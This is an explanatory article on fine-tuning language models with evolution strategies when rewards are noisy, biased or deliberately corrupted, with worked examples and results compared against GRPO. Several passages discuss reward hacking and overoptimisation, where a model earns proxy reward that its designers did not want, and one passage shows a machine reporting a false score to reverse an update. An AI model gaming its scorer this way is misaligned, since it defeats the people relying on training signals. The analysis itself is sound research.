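# Evolution strategies under noisy, adversarial and preference-based rewards

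## What are evolution strategies, and what kinds of reward can they be given?

Evolution strategies (ES) are optimisation methods that improve a system by making random changes to its parameters and moving towards the changes that scored well. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed them in Germany in the 1960s and 1970s. They are black-box methods because they need only a single score for each trial, with no information about how it was produced.

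Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, applied ES to deep neural networks. They trained networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots, with results comparable to reinforcement learning (RL), the standard family of methods for learning from rewards. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models of up to 14 billion weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Earlier ES work had stopped at a few million weights, and language models had seemed out of reach. The method tried only 30 random changes per step and matched or beat RL on several tasks.

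A short program could check the answer in nearly all of those tasks. No such program can check for much of what people want from a language model, such as helpfulness or tact. A trained network, another language model or people have to score these qualities instead, and all of them make mistakes. Success with checking programs doesn't establish whether ES remains competitive with error-prone scores.

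### One iteration of the loop

ES starts from a model with weights θ and repeats four steps.

1. Draw N lists of random numbers, ε₁ to ε_N, with one number per weight, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Build N candidates, which are copies of the model with weights θ + σεₙ. The candidates together form the population, and σ, the perturbation scale, sets how far each one strays from θ.
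3. Have each candidate answer the same batch of prompts and average its rewards into a single number Rₙ, its fitness.
4. Turn each fitness into a z-score, Zₙ = (Rₙ − mean) / (standard deviation), and update the weights: θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zₙεₙ, where α is the learning rate.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a model has two weights, θ = (0.50, −0.30), with σ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, and four candidates each answer the same 20 questions.

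| Candidate | Noise ε | Weights θ + σε | Correct of 20 | Fitness R | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, −0.5) | (0.60, −0.35) | 17 | 0.85 | 1.4 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1.0) | (0.55, −0.20) | 11 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| 3 | (−1.5, 0.5) | (0.35, −0.25) | 9 | 0.45 | −0.2 |
| 4 | (−0.5, −1.0) | (0.45, −0.40) | 3 | 0.15 | −1.4 |

The mean fitness is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.25 (dividing by N, as the pseudo-code in *ESSAM* (2026) does). The sum of Zₙεₙ is 1.4 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.7 = 2.5 for the first weight and −0.7 + 0.2 − 0.1 + 1.4 = 0.8 for the second. Dividing these sums by four and multiplying by 0.05 gives a step of about (0.031, 0.010), so the new weights are (0.531, −0.290).

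The update raised the second weight even though the best candidate, candidate 1, had lowered it. This happened mainly because candidate 4 had lowered that weight further and scored terribly. Bad candidates carry as much information as good ones, so a wrong score does as much harm on a bad candidate as on a good one.

Qiu and colleagues used N = 30, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005 for every model in their experiments on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. They stored only the random seed for each list of noise and regenerated the noise when needed, which saves a lot of memory. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) used far larger populations in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, training a language model from scratch with up to 1,048,576 candidates per step and a less computationally demanding form of noise.

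### What the loop climbs, and why scores are enough

The procedure looks like a heuristic, but it climbs a definite function:

J_σ(θ) = E[R(θ + σε)]

This is the average reward over all candidates that adding noise of scale σ to θ could produce. Salimans and colleagues describe it as a Gaussian-blurred version of the original reward.

Climbing a function normally takes its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. Backpropagation, the usual way of training neural networks, computes gradients by working backwards through every layer. ES avoids this because of where θ sits in the formula. The average runs over possible candidates, each weighted by how likely the noise is to produce it. Moving θ changes those likelihoods and leaves the reward of any particular candidate alone, so the derivative falls on the bell curve, which has a simple formula, and never on R. The result is

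∇J_σ(θ) = (1/σ) · E[R(θ + σε) · ε]

and the average of Rₙεₙ/σ over a random population estimates it without bias, meaning that the estimate is right on average.

For example, suppose a model has one weight and answers correctly only when that weight is above zero. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is flat on both sides of zero, so at a weight of −σ its slope is zero and gives no direction. But about 16% of the candidates sampled around that weight land above zero and score 1. The noise added to them is positive, and J_σ has a slope of about 0.24/σ there.

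The update in step 4 differs slightly from the exact formula. Subtracting the mean has almost no effect on the average update, since a constant multiplied by ε averages to zero. Dividing by the standard deviation changes a step's length but not its direction, and α includes the factor 1/σ. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found z-scores key to effective training. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) notes that some implementations use ranks instead. In the toy case, ranks would give the gap between 17 and 11 correct answers the same weight as the gap between 11 and 9.

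The perturbation scale σ affects how much the candidates' rewards differ. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) took checkpoints from training on Sudoku and Countdown, generated 300 perturbed copies of each at various scales, and scored them on a fixed set of 800 problems. Around the untrained base model, the mean reward barely changed as σ grew, while the spread of rewards rose roughly in proportion to σ. A very large σ almost guaranteed that no copy beat its parent. A small σ is safer for the model, but it makes the differences between candidates small enough that a scorer's errors can easily hide them.

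All of this holds for any R the experimenter supplies. The blur can average away an error in R that affects only a region of weights much narrower than σ, but an error that covers the whole neighbourhood remains, and ES optimizes for it along with the rest of R.

### How GRPO differs

Most comparisons set ES against Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an RL method that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses from a single model (64 in that paper). It scores each response, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the response's advantage, applies to every token (word or word fragment) in that response. Backpropagation then makes the tokens of above-average responses more likely and those of below-average responses less likely. A clipping rule limits how much one update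 can gain from changing a token's probability.

The normalisation is the same as in ES, except that it covers responses to one prompt rather than copies of the whole model.

ES and GRPO explore differently. GRPO draws every token at random, so a thousand-token answer involves a thousand random choices, of which perhaps a handful mattered. Salimans and colleagues showed that the variance of this kind of gradient estimate grows nearly linearly with the number of choices, whereas the corresponding term for ES does not depend on it. ES makes a single random draw, in the weights, before the candidate writes anything. Qiu and colleagues even had each candidate always pick its most likely token, so that all differences in reward came from the weights. The drawback is that ES has to search billions of dimensions. For general non-smooth problems, the theoretical number of steps grows linearly with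 the number of weights. Salimans and colleagues replied that the intrinsic difficulty of the problem matters more than the number of weights. Qiu and colleagues needed a population of only 30 for billions of weights, which looks like good evidence for that view, though they call the result counterintuitive and leave the explanation open.

Evolution strategies also assign credit less finely than GRPO. In the notation of *DART-ES* (2026), a candidate's fitness is Rₙ = (1/B) · Σ r(yⱼ), the average of its rewards over the B prompts in the batch. A candidate that solves the first prompt and fails the second gets the same fitness as one that does the reverse, whereas GRPO distinguishes the two cases. Averaging loses this information, but it also reduces the effect of any single bad score.

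As DeepSeek runs it, GRPO has one more term, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model, usually the one training started from. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(new ‖ old) = E[log(new probability / old probability)]

with the average taken over outputs of the new model. It is zero when the two models behave identically. If a model used to split its answers evenly between "yes" and "no" and now says "yes" 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), about 0.37 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The penalty discourages the model from wandering into strange outputs that happen to score well.

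The basic ES loop has no such penalty, and low drift on the trained task does not imply low drift elsewhere. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a four-billion-weight model on several tasks in sequence, with either ES or GRPO, whose penalty they switched off. After the first task, Countdown, ES had moved the model's outputs on that task by 0.21 nats and GRPO by 0.38. But later training on mathematics shifted the model's outputs on chemistry questions by 0.62 nats under ES and 0.01 under GRPO. The numbers varied a lot between random seeds, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

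### Where the reward comes from

Evolution strategies (ES) can use any function that gives a candidate a numerical score as its fitness. Neither ES nor RL needs a differentiable reward, since RL differentiates the token probabilities instead, but ES has the extra freedom to reward a property of the model as a whole. For example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) rewards agreement between a model's answer to a question and its separate answer about whether it knows the answer. This agreement depends on both outputs, so it is hard to credit to either one.

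The simplest source of reward is a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. For Countdown with the numbers 100, 50, 6 and 3 and the target 950, the program evaluates the proposed expression, say 100 × (6 + 3) + 50, and checks whether the result equals 950. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of training a reasoning model, describes verifiers that compare final answers in mathematics and run code against test cases.

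A hand-written rule is just as mechanical, but it measures a proxy for what its designer wants. To train for brevity, Qiu and colleagues used R = −|len(y) − len(s)|, which penalizes the difference in length between the model's response y and a short reference answer s. If the model is asked for the capital of France and the reference is "Paris", a 25-character sentence scores −20, while "Paris" and "Qxzvw" both score 0 because they are the same length as the reference.

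The proxy reward is the score that training optimises, and the gold reward is the quality that score is meant to represent. In experiments, the score from a larger and better reward model often serves as the gold reward. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high proxy reward through behaviour its designers did not want.

Where nobody can write the rule, people usually train a network to imitate judgements, and this network is the reward model. Judges tend to find it easier to choose between two answers than to mark one out of ten, so the data consist of comparisons. The standard way of turning comparisons into scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score s and sets

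P(A beats B) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring option has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if the gap is 2. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising −log P(winner beats loser) over all pairs.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. *DeepSeekMath* notes that the comparisons are typically between outputs for the same question, so the data do not determine how high scores on one prompt should be relative to scores on another. In ES, every candidate answers the same batch of prompts, so an arbitrary offset on one prompt shifts all the fitnesses equally, and subtracting the mean removes it. Subtracting the mean does not correct for differences in scale, so if the reward model spreads its scores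 more widely on some prompts than on others, those prompts dominate each candidate's average. GRPO avoids this by dividing by the standard deviation of the scores on each prompt.

An AI judge is a language model instructed to grade or compare answers. It can score candidates directly, which requires another model call for each response, or it can supply the training data for a reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* trained its helpfulness reward model on judgments from an earlier DeepSeek model, which compared pairs of responses. The company kept 66,000 pairs on which the judgment was clear. It chose not to use a learned reward model for reasoning tasks because it had seen such models become subject to reward hacking in large-scale training.

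The last kind of reward comes from people judging the candidates' outputs directly. A person who says only which of two options is better is a comparison oracle. This doesn't fit the loop as it stands, because step 4 needs a number for each candidate. A fairly natural solution is to ask for comparisons within mirrored pairs, θ + σε and θ − σε, which Salimans and colleagues used to evaluate noise. Knowing which of the two is better is enough to give a direction to move in.

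### Three ways for a reward to be wrong

Write Gₙ for the gold reward of candidate n. For an honest scorer the fitness that reaches the loop is

Rₙ = Gₙ + bₙ + ξₙ

where ξₙ is random error, independent from one candidate to the next and averaging to zero over repeated scoring, and bₙ is systematic bias, which comes out the same however often the scorer repeats the measurement. A dishonest scorer can make Rₙ anything at all.

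A tired annotator who marks one answer in ten wrongly, with no pattern to the mistakes, introduces random error. In the toy iteration above, candidate 2 had 11 correct answers and candidate 3 had 9. With this annotator, candidate 3 would score at least as high as candidate 2 more than a quarter of the time. Using more prompts or marking the answers repeatedly is an effective remedy.

Using more prompts does not correct a systematic bias, such as a judge's preference for long answers, because it only measures the preference more precisely. The harm comes from the part of the bias that differs between candidates. If a judge adds 0.1 to every candidate's fitness, the z-score removes the addition, but a judge that prefers long answers will in every iteration favour perturbations that make the model wordier. DeepSeek guarded against this by keeping the preferred and rejected responses in its data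 comparable in length. Its judge was also biased towards whichever response it read first, so DeepSeek queried it four times per pair, randomised the order of the responses each time and averaged the verdicts. Random ordering turns this bias into random error, which averaging can reduce.

Rewards can also be corrupted deliberately, by someone who wants the wrong answer. In the parallel version of ES that Salimans and colleagues designed, many machines each evaluate a candidate and send the others only its score. The others can rebuild the candidate from its random seed, but they can check the score only by running the evaluation again. Suppose the machine with candidate 4, the worst in the toy example, reports a score of 1,000 instead of the true 0.15. Candidate 4's z-score becomes 1.73, the other three all fall to about −0.58, and the new weights are (0.489, −0.329). Both weights have moved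 in the opposite direction from the honest update. Using ranks would remove the effect of the false score's size, but the worst candidate would still rank first.

### What "competitive" can mean

Claims that ES competes with RL can refer to three different quantities.

Proxy reward is the easiest measure to report. It shows which method, after training, scores higher on the reward it optimised. When the verifier is sound, this comparison is almost enough to decide which method is better.

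With a learned or human score, the gold reward matters more than the proxy reward. A strong optimiser may get a higher proxy reward because it found more of the scorer's mistakes. Past some point, the proxy reward can keep rising while the gold reward falls, which is called overoptimisation. It is also easy to mistake a method that has not optimised very far for one that is less prone to exploiting the scorer's mistakes, so a fair comparison of gold rewards has to hold something else equal, such as the proxy reward or the KL divergence.

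ES and RL can be compared using the same number of reward queries or the same amount of computation. The choice matters a great deal because ES skips backpropagation, so each scored response takes less computation than it does in RL. In the Atari experiments of Salimans and colleagues, ES needed 3 to 10 times as much data as a standard RL method to reach the same performance on most games, partly offset by a roughly threefold saving in computation. Qiu and colleagues gave ES and RL the same number of scored samples on Countdown. Ba and colleagues instead matched computation, using 32 perturbations for ES and 8 responses per prompt for GRPO. If each perturbed model answers each prompt once, ES gets four times as many reward queries as GRPO.

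An automatic verifier can easily score large numbers of responses, but human scoring takes much more work. Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies to train on 200 Countdown problems for 500 iterations with 30 candidates. If every candidate answered every problem in each iteration, that required three million scored responses, whereas DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs. RL also needs many scored responses. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained on rule-based rewards alone, used about 5.3 million (10,400 steps of 512), though it was a much larger model working on much harder problems. Direct human scoring is impractical at these volumes for either method, and methods compared at equal computation can differ fourfold in the number of labels they need.

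## How do evolution strategies compare with reinforcement learning when answers can be checked?

The best-known results comparing evolution strategies (ES) with reinforcement learning (RL) come from Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using both methods. They gave ES and RL the same number of scored responses and tested the models on 2,000 new problems.

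The RL baselines included GRPO and its older relative PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which trains a second network to estimate how well a response is going. For these, Qiu and colleagues tried four combinations of learning rate and KL penalty per model and kept the best. The revised paper of February 2026 adds stronger GRPO and Dr. GRPO baselines built with VERL, an RL library meant for production use. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that, in this paper, drops the KL penalty and the division by the standard deviation.

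| Model | Before training | Best tuned PPO or GRPO | Best VERL run | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0% | 32.5% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 50.2% | 61.2% |

ES came first on all seven models, but the margin depends heavily on the RL implementation. On the smallest Qwen model, RL appears unable to learn the task in the tuned runs, but it comes within 0.9 points of ES with VERL. With 2,000 test problems, that gap is smaller than its standard error of about 1.1 points. The 16.7-point gap on Qwen-2.5-3B is much too large to be explained by sampling error.

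The caption of the results table describes a separate hyperparameter search for every RL experiment, but according to the appendix, the VERL runs used the library's default configuration for mathematics, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The strongest baselines in most rows were therefore not tuned. Qiu and colleagues themselves found that RL made little progress unless the learning rate and KL penalty were set precisely, so the true gaps may well be smaller.

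Hoy and colleagues tried four learning rates for GRPO on a newer model, Qwen3-4B, and chose 10⁻⁵, ten times the VERL default. In their single-task runs, GRPO reached 74.5% on Countdown, against 75.1% for ES after 100 iterations and 78.6% after 300. ES with 300 iterations also led on mathematics (74.0% to 68.8%), chemistry questions (76.5% to 74.9%) and reading comprehension (88.1% to 86.6%). With 100 iterations, ES fell behind GRPO on chemistry. Differences of this size are hard to interpret because the tables for the two methods list different average mathematics scores even for the untrained model, 61.4% in one and 66.2% in the other.

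On harder mathematics, Qiu and colleagues compared ES with three published RL models of about 7 billion weights and found it competitive on five benchmarks. They had no separate validation set, so they chose which ES checkpoints to report partly by their scores on those same benchmarks, which biases the comparison somewhat towards ES. ES also raised a 14-billion-weight model's score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual pattern puzzles, from 0.2% to 29.5%, but they did not run RL themselves for comparison.

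### EGGROLL and larger populations

A population of 30 is small by the historical standards of ES because of a hardware limit. Each candidate has different weights, so a graphics processor has to load a new set for each one and then does very little arithmetic with it. EGGROLL, Sarkar and colleagues' method, avoids this problem by restricting the form of the noise.

Most of a network's weights sit in matrices. For a matrix M with m rows and n columns, ordinary ES draws mn random numbers. EGGROLL draws two thin matrices, A with m rows and r columns and B with n rows and r columns, and uses

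E = (1/√r) · ABᵀ

as the noise. With r = 1 and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that takes 8,192 random numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The saving in computation comes from splitting the product with an input x:

(M + σE)x = Mx + (σ/√r) · A(Bᵀx)

Computing Mx takes the most compute, but it uses the same matrix for every candidate, so the hardware can process the whole population together. The part that differs between candidates takes two multiplications that need little compute. Each candidate's noise is low-rank, but the update adds up the noise of many candidates, so it doesn't have to be low-rank. EGGROLL runs at up to 91% of the speed of text generation alone.

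Sarkar and colleagues tested EGGROLL against GRPO on RWKV-7, a recurrent language model. On one processor and in the same amount of time, a version with 1.5 billion weights reached 35% on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. The choice of model helps ES here because RWKV's memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text, which leaves room for 1,024 simultaneous responses under EGGROLL, compared with 64 under GRPO.

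EGGROLL appears to have used many more scored responses than GRPO to win. It made 618 updates and GRPO made 915. If each update used one full batch of responses, EGGROLL used about 633,000 scores and GRPO about 59,000, a factor of roughly eleven. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which EGGROLL also won, the same calculation gives a factor of about 24. If each score cost money, that difference would be decisive, and the experiment gives no reason to think EGGROLL would win with equal numbers of scores.

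The advantage disappears on a standard transformer. Sarkar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 40,000 mathematics questions and took the RL figures from an earlier paper with a matching set-up.

| Benchmark | Before training | EGGROLL | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50.2% | 75.8% | 67.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 24.4% | 37.3% | 33.5% |
| AIME24 | 10.0% | 13.3% | 16.7% |
| AMC | 33.7% | 49.4% | 49.4% |
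| MinervaMath | 21.7% | 31.3% | 40.1% |
| Average | 28.0% | 41.4% | 41.4% |

The two methods have identical averages but improved on different benchmarks. I would put little weight on AIME24, because it has only 30 questions and the methods differ by a single answer.

Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, analyzed how EGGROLL's restricted noise affects the search. With ordinary Gaussian noise, the average update is the gradient of the blurred reward. EGGROLL uses non-Gaussian noise but keeps the Gaussian update formula, and this mismatch damps some directions more than others. The average update may then not be the gradient of any function. Kaya and Hashemi constructed a reward function of four weights where EGGROLL at rank one moves away from a maximum it should settle on.

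The flaw is real, but it seems to matter very little in practice. Their example uses σ = 1, a thousand times the usual value for language models. The leading error shrinks in proportion to σ²/r and vanishes when the reward is a quadratic function of the weights. In small blocks of a real model, the average update pointed in nearly the same direction as the backpropagated gradient, with a cosine similarity of about 0.98 at every rank they tried. Rank-one noise also increases the variance of the update only slightly, by 0.098% for a matrix of width 4,096 under a local linear approximation.

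The perturbation scale, σ, matters far more. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.004 cut the mean reward by 70% to 100% in the two smaller Qwen3 models tested, so there is little room to use larger perturbations to outweigh a scorer's errors.

Kaya and Hashemi also proposed a variant called LOO-ROLL, which needs one evaluation per perturbation instead of two. EGGROLL evaluates candidates in mirrored pairs, while LOO-ROLL tests only θ + σε and subtracts the average score of the other candidates from each candidate's score. In the same running time, LOO-ROLL beat EGGROLL significantly in 11 of 14 settings. For a 14-billion-weight model on MATH-500, accuracy rose from 44.7% to 52.8%, because LOO-ROLL completed about 523 updates in the time EGGROLL needed for 200.

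With the same number of updates and evaluations, almost all of the gain vanished, even though individual updates were about half as noisy. Halving the evaluations while keeping the number of updates fixed did little harm on GSM8K and MATH-500, but lowered Countdown scores by about 4 points for the two smaller Qwen3 models. This second comparison is the relevant one when scores are expensive to obtain, and it suggests that some of the usual evaluations are unnecessary. These experiments compare LOO-ROLL with EGGROLL and do not directly test RL.

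### Different weights behind similar scores

ES and GRPO can produce models with the same accuracy but very different weights. When Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, ES moved the weights a distance of 87.3 from their starting point, while GRPO moved them 1.0. GRPO left about 88% of the weights essentially unchanged, compared with fewer than 4% for ES.

Most of the movement under ES is a random walk. Take a weight that has no effect on the reward. Its noise is unrelated to the z-scores, but the update adds (α/N) · Σ Zₙεₙ to it anyway. The squared z-scores sum to N, so this sum has variance α²/N. Over T iterations and d such weights, the expected squared distance is

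α²Td/N

With α = 0.00075, T = 100, N = 30 and d = 4 billion, the formula gives a squared distance of 7,500, or a distance of 86.6. This is within 1% of the measured distance, though the formula assumes that no weight affects the task. After four tasks, or 400 iterations, the predicted distance is 173.2 and the measured distance was 173.0. Qiu and colleagues likewise found that the weight changes in most of their Countdown models were almost indistinguishable from a random walk.

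The model still learns because the small useful parts of successive updates point in a similar direction and accumulate, while the random parts mostly cancel. Hoy and colleagues also mixed the ES and GRPO weights in various proportions and found no sharp drop in accuracy. The two solutions lie on the same plateau of accuracy, although ES moved a long way across it.

The formula does not depend on the quality of the reward. Z-scores have the same spread whether or not the fitnesses carry information, so a scorer that returned pure noise would move the weights as far as a perfect one.

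### Forgetting

This wandering can harm the model's other abilities, because the plateau isn't flat for everything the model can do. According to Hoy and colleagues, Abdi and colleagues found that ES caused much more forgetting than GRPO in two models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights, and attributed this to ES's larger and less sparse weight changes.

When Hoy and colleagues trained models on tasks in sequence, performance on the earlier tasks dropped sharply with 300 ES iterations per task. It fell less with 100, and they describe ES as competitive under that limit. That description is a bit generous, because average Countdown accuracy on Qwen3-4B fell from 74.5% to 64.9% under ES by the end of the sequence, with large differences between seeds, while under GRPO it rose slightly from 69.2% to 70.5%. On Llama-3.2-3B, where they ran a single seed, ES raised Countdown accuracy from 2.4% to 37.4%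 but then lost about half of that gain, ending at 20.3%, while accuracy under GRPO rose from 37.8% to 40.3%.

Results on general abilities were more mixed. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under ES and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, scores rose 2.2 points under ES and fell 1.3 points under GRPO. ES training on the first two tasks also raised chemistry accuracy by about 6 points before any chemistry training.

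The random-walk formula suggests two ways to reduce forgetting. Doubling the population halves the squared drift per iteration without reducing the average progress. Halving the learning rate and running twice as many iterations halves the total squared drift for the same total progress. Both methods double the number of scored responses, so they cost more if the user pays for scoring.

### Variety of answers

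Accuracy on a single attempt also doesn't show how many different solutions a model can find. Researchers usually measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train Qwen3-1.7B on either pass@1 or pass@4. Training for pass@4 increased the number of distinct answers among four samples, while training for pass@1 made the model converge towards a single answer. This suggests that searching in weight space doesn't preserve variety unless the objective rewards it.

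If a model solves a problem with probability p, its expected pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is a smooth function of p. Sarkar and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the case when they say that RL cannot easily optimize pass@k because it is not differentiable. ES is convenient, though, because the experimenter can change the objective without deriving a new update rule.

### What a verifier supplies

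All of these comparisons rely on scores that remain trustworthy while the model changes. Suppose a verifier rejects a fraction a of correct answers and accepts a fraction b of wrong ones. A candidate with true accuracy p then has an expected fitness of

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b = b + (1 − a − b)p

If a and b are the same for every candidate, this is linear in p, and increasing as long as a + b is below 1. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, candidates with true accuracies of 0.85 and 0.15 would score about 0.77 and 0.18. The z-score removes both the offset and the compression, so with enough prompts the update is the same as with a perfect verifier.

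A low error rate helps, but a constant one keeps the search moving in the right direction. A reward model is trained on a particular set of responses, and its errors can change as training produces responses unlike those. A program that evaluates an arithmetic expression applies the same rule to every expression, whatever text surrounds it.

Real verifiers have this property only for the exact thing they check. Qiu and colleagues print a model's response to a Countdown problem where the goal is to make 17 from 49, 41 and 73. The model miscalculates 49 + 41 as 80, so it rejects 49 + 41 − 73, which is a correct solution. It then gets all three of its multiplications wrong before arriving at 49 − (73 − 41). The response received full marks. That score is right for the final expression but badly wrong for the reasoning, and training on it rewards both.

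Formatting can make the checker's error rate differ between candidates. In the mathematics experiments of Qiu and colleagues, the program scores the final answer inside a box, giving 1 for an exact match with the reference and 0 otherwise. A candidate that solves a problem but omits the box scores the same as one that fails. A perturbation that only makes the model use the box more reliably therefore raises its fitness without improving its mathematics. This error is fairly benign because the gain stops once every answer is in a box, but it can make a reported improvement look like better reasoning.

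Wrong acceptances are more worrying because there may be no such limit. On yes-or-no reading questions, a model that ignores the passage and guesses at random will be right half the time. For ARC-AGI, Qiu and colleagues had the model write a program that transforms one grid into another, and told it in the prompt not to hard-code the solutions to the examples. They needed the warning because a program that memorised the tested cases would pass the same finite set of tests as one that applied a general rule. Adding hidden test inputs makes that shortcut harder to exploit.

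Countdown is close to ideal in this respect, since the expression itself is everything the task asks for.

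## How much does random error in the reward slow evolution strategies down?

Random error in a candidate's fitness averages to zero, so evolution strategies (ES) still climb the right function on average. But the error makes each update point uphill less accurately, so ES need to score more candidates to compensate.

### Signal, noise and population size

For small perturbations the reward is roughly linear in the weights:

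R(θ + σε) ≈ R(θ) + σ g·ε

Here g is the gradient and |g| is its length. Let the random error ξ have variance τ². Once the mean is subtracted, candidate n's score is σ g·εₙ + ξₙ. The first term is the signal, and its variance across candidates is σ²|g|². The ratio of noise to signal is therefore

ρ = τ² / (σ²|g|²)

The update averages each score multiplied by its perturbation. Along g this average comes to σ|g|, and the errors add nothing to it on average. In each of the other d − 1 directions the average should be zero, but a population of N leaves a random remainder with variance (σ²|g|² + τ²)/N. Adding up the squares of all these remainders gives the sideways part of the update. The share of the update's squared length that lies along the gradient, which is the squared cosine of the angle between them, is then

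cos² ≈ 1 / (1 + (d/N)(1 + ρ))

Without scoring error, this matches the variance Kaya and Hashemi derived for ordinary Gaussian noise, where the squared error is (d + 1)/N times the squared gradient.

The noise and the population appear only as the ratio (1 + ρ)/N, so when the noise is as large as the signal (ρ = 1), the population must double to restore the same angle. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 candidates, that much noise lowers the squared cosine only from 0.99 to 0.98, so doubling the population is not worthwhile. With four billion weights and 30 candidates, it halves the squared cosine, from 7.5 to 3.75 billionths.

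An experimenter can also compensate for the noise by running more iterations instead of enlarging the population. With z-scores, each iteration moves the weights α/√(1 + ρ) along the gradient and adds α²d/N to the squared distance of the random walk. If total progress along the gradient and the total squared distance of the random walk are both held fixed, the number of candidates scored over the run is proportional to 1 + ρ. When ρ = 1, the experimenter can offset the noise by doubling the population and raising α by a factor of √2, or by doubling the iterations and lowering α by the same factor.

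Dirk Arnold and Hans-Georg Beyer found the same factor of 1/√(1 + ρ) in the early 2000s, when they analysed ES on a bowl-shaped test function with noisy scores. As the search nears the bottom of the bowl, the signal shrinks while the noise stays the same size, so noise that is harmless early in a run eventually stalls progress some distance from the optimum.

Sarkar and colleagues proved that ES updates become linear in high dimensions if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. For four billion weights, 1/√d is about 0.000016, far below the usual σ of 0.001. The theorem specifies how fast σ must shrink as d grows, not how small it must be for a given d, so it neither justifies nor rules out the linear approximation here.

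### Fewer dimensions may matter

Populations of 30 work even with a squared cosine of a few billionths, probably in part because most of the sideways movement does not harm task performance. If the reward curves appreciably in only r directions, the search can drift in the others with little harm, and r replaces d in the formula. With r = 100 and N = 30, the useful share of the squared movement is 23% without noise and 13% at ρ = 1. Offsetting noise as large as the signal still requires doubling the population, but the useful share is much larger to begin with.

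In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) use the same idea to explain why ES tolerates large learning rates. A worst-case bound on curvature would limit the learning rate to about 5 × 10⁻⁷ at σ = 0.001, while working runs use 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. A random step is mostly affected by the average curvature, which is tiny if nearly all the curvature is in a few directions. They took their estimate of about 100 such directions from Liang and colleagues' study of fine-tuning landscapes and did not verify it for their own models, so it is best read as an order of magnitude.

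Low effective dimension makes noise less damaging to the task being trained, but does nothing to prevent the forgetting that Hoy and colleagues observed on other tasks.

### A checker that flips some answers

The commonest kind of random error in a checkable task is a wrong verdict. Write a for the false-positive rate (wrong answers accepted) and b for the false-negative rate (correct answers rejected), the reverse of the earlier letters. The expected score of a candidate with true accuracy p is then

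a + (1 − a − b)p

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, prove the same relation for single responses. With constant error rates a and b, the scores preserve the order of the candidates if a + b is below 1, carry no information if it equals 1, and reverse the order if it is above 1.

The four candidates in the toy example answered 17, 11, 9 and 3 of 20 questions correctly. Here we set a = 0.1 and b = 0.2.

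| Candidate | True accuracy | Expected score | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.695 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.485 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.415 | 0.078 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.205 | 0.071 |

On average, the candidates are still ranked in the correct order, but every gap between them shrinks to 70% of its true size. With 20 questions, candidate 3 outscores candidate 2 in roughly 20% of iterations. With 200 questions and the same accuracies, that would fall to about 2%. The best and worst candidates almost never swap places, even with 20 questions.

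For this population ρ is only 0.2, because the toy candidates differ so much. Real candidates at σ = 0.001 can be much more alike. If their true accuracies had a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 0.02, then ρ would be about 32 with 20 questions, 3.2 with 200 and 0.32 with 2,000. The harm done by the same checker could therefore vary greatly between runs, from almost none to enough to ruin the run, depending on how much the candidates differ.

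Knowing a and b doesn't help ES much. Cai and colleagues correct each reward to (r − a)/(1 − a − b), which is right on average. With these rates, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14. But the correction shifts and scales every fitness equally, and the z-score removes both changes, so the ES update is unchanged. Cai and colleagues point out the same problem in GRPO, so they apply their corrections after normalisation.

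### Where to spend the scored responses

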